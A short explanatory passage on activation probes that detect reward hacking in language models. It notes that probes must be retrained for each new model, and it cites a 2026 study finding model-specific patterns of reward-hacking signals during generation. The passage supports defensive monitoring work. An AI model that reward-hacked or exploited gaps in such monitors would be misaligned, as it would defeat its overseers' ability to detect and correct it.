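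A company that switches to a different model needs to train a new probe, not just retest the old one, because the old probe's weights were fitted to the old model's activations. It may also need to adjust its rule for when to raise an alarm. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that each model had its own pattern of reward-hacking signals over the course of a response.
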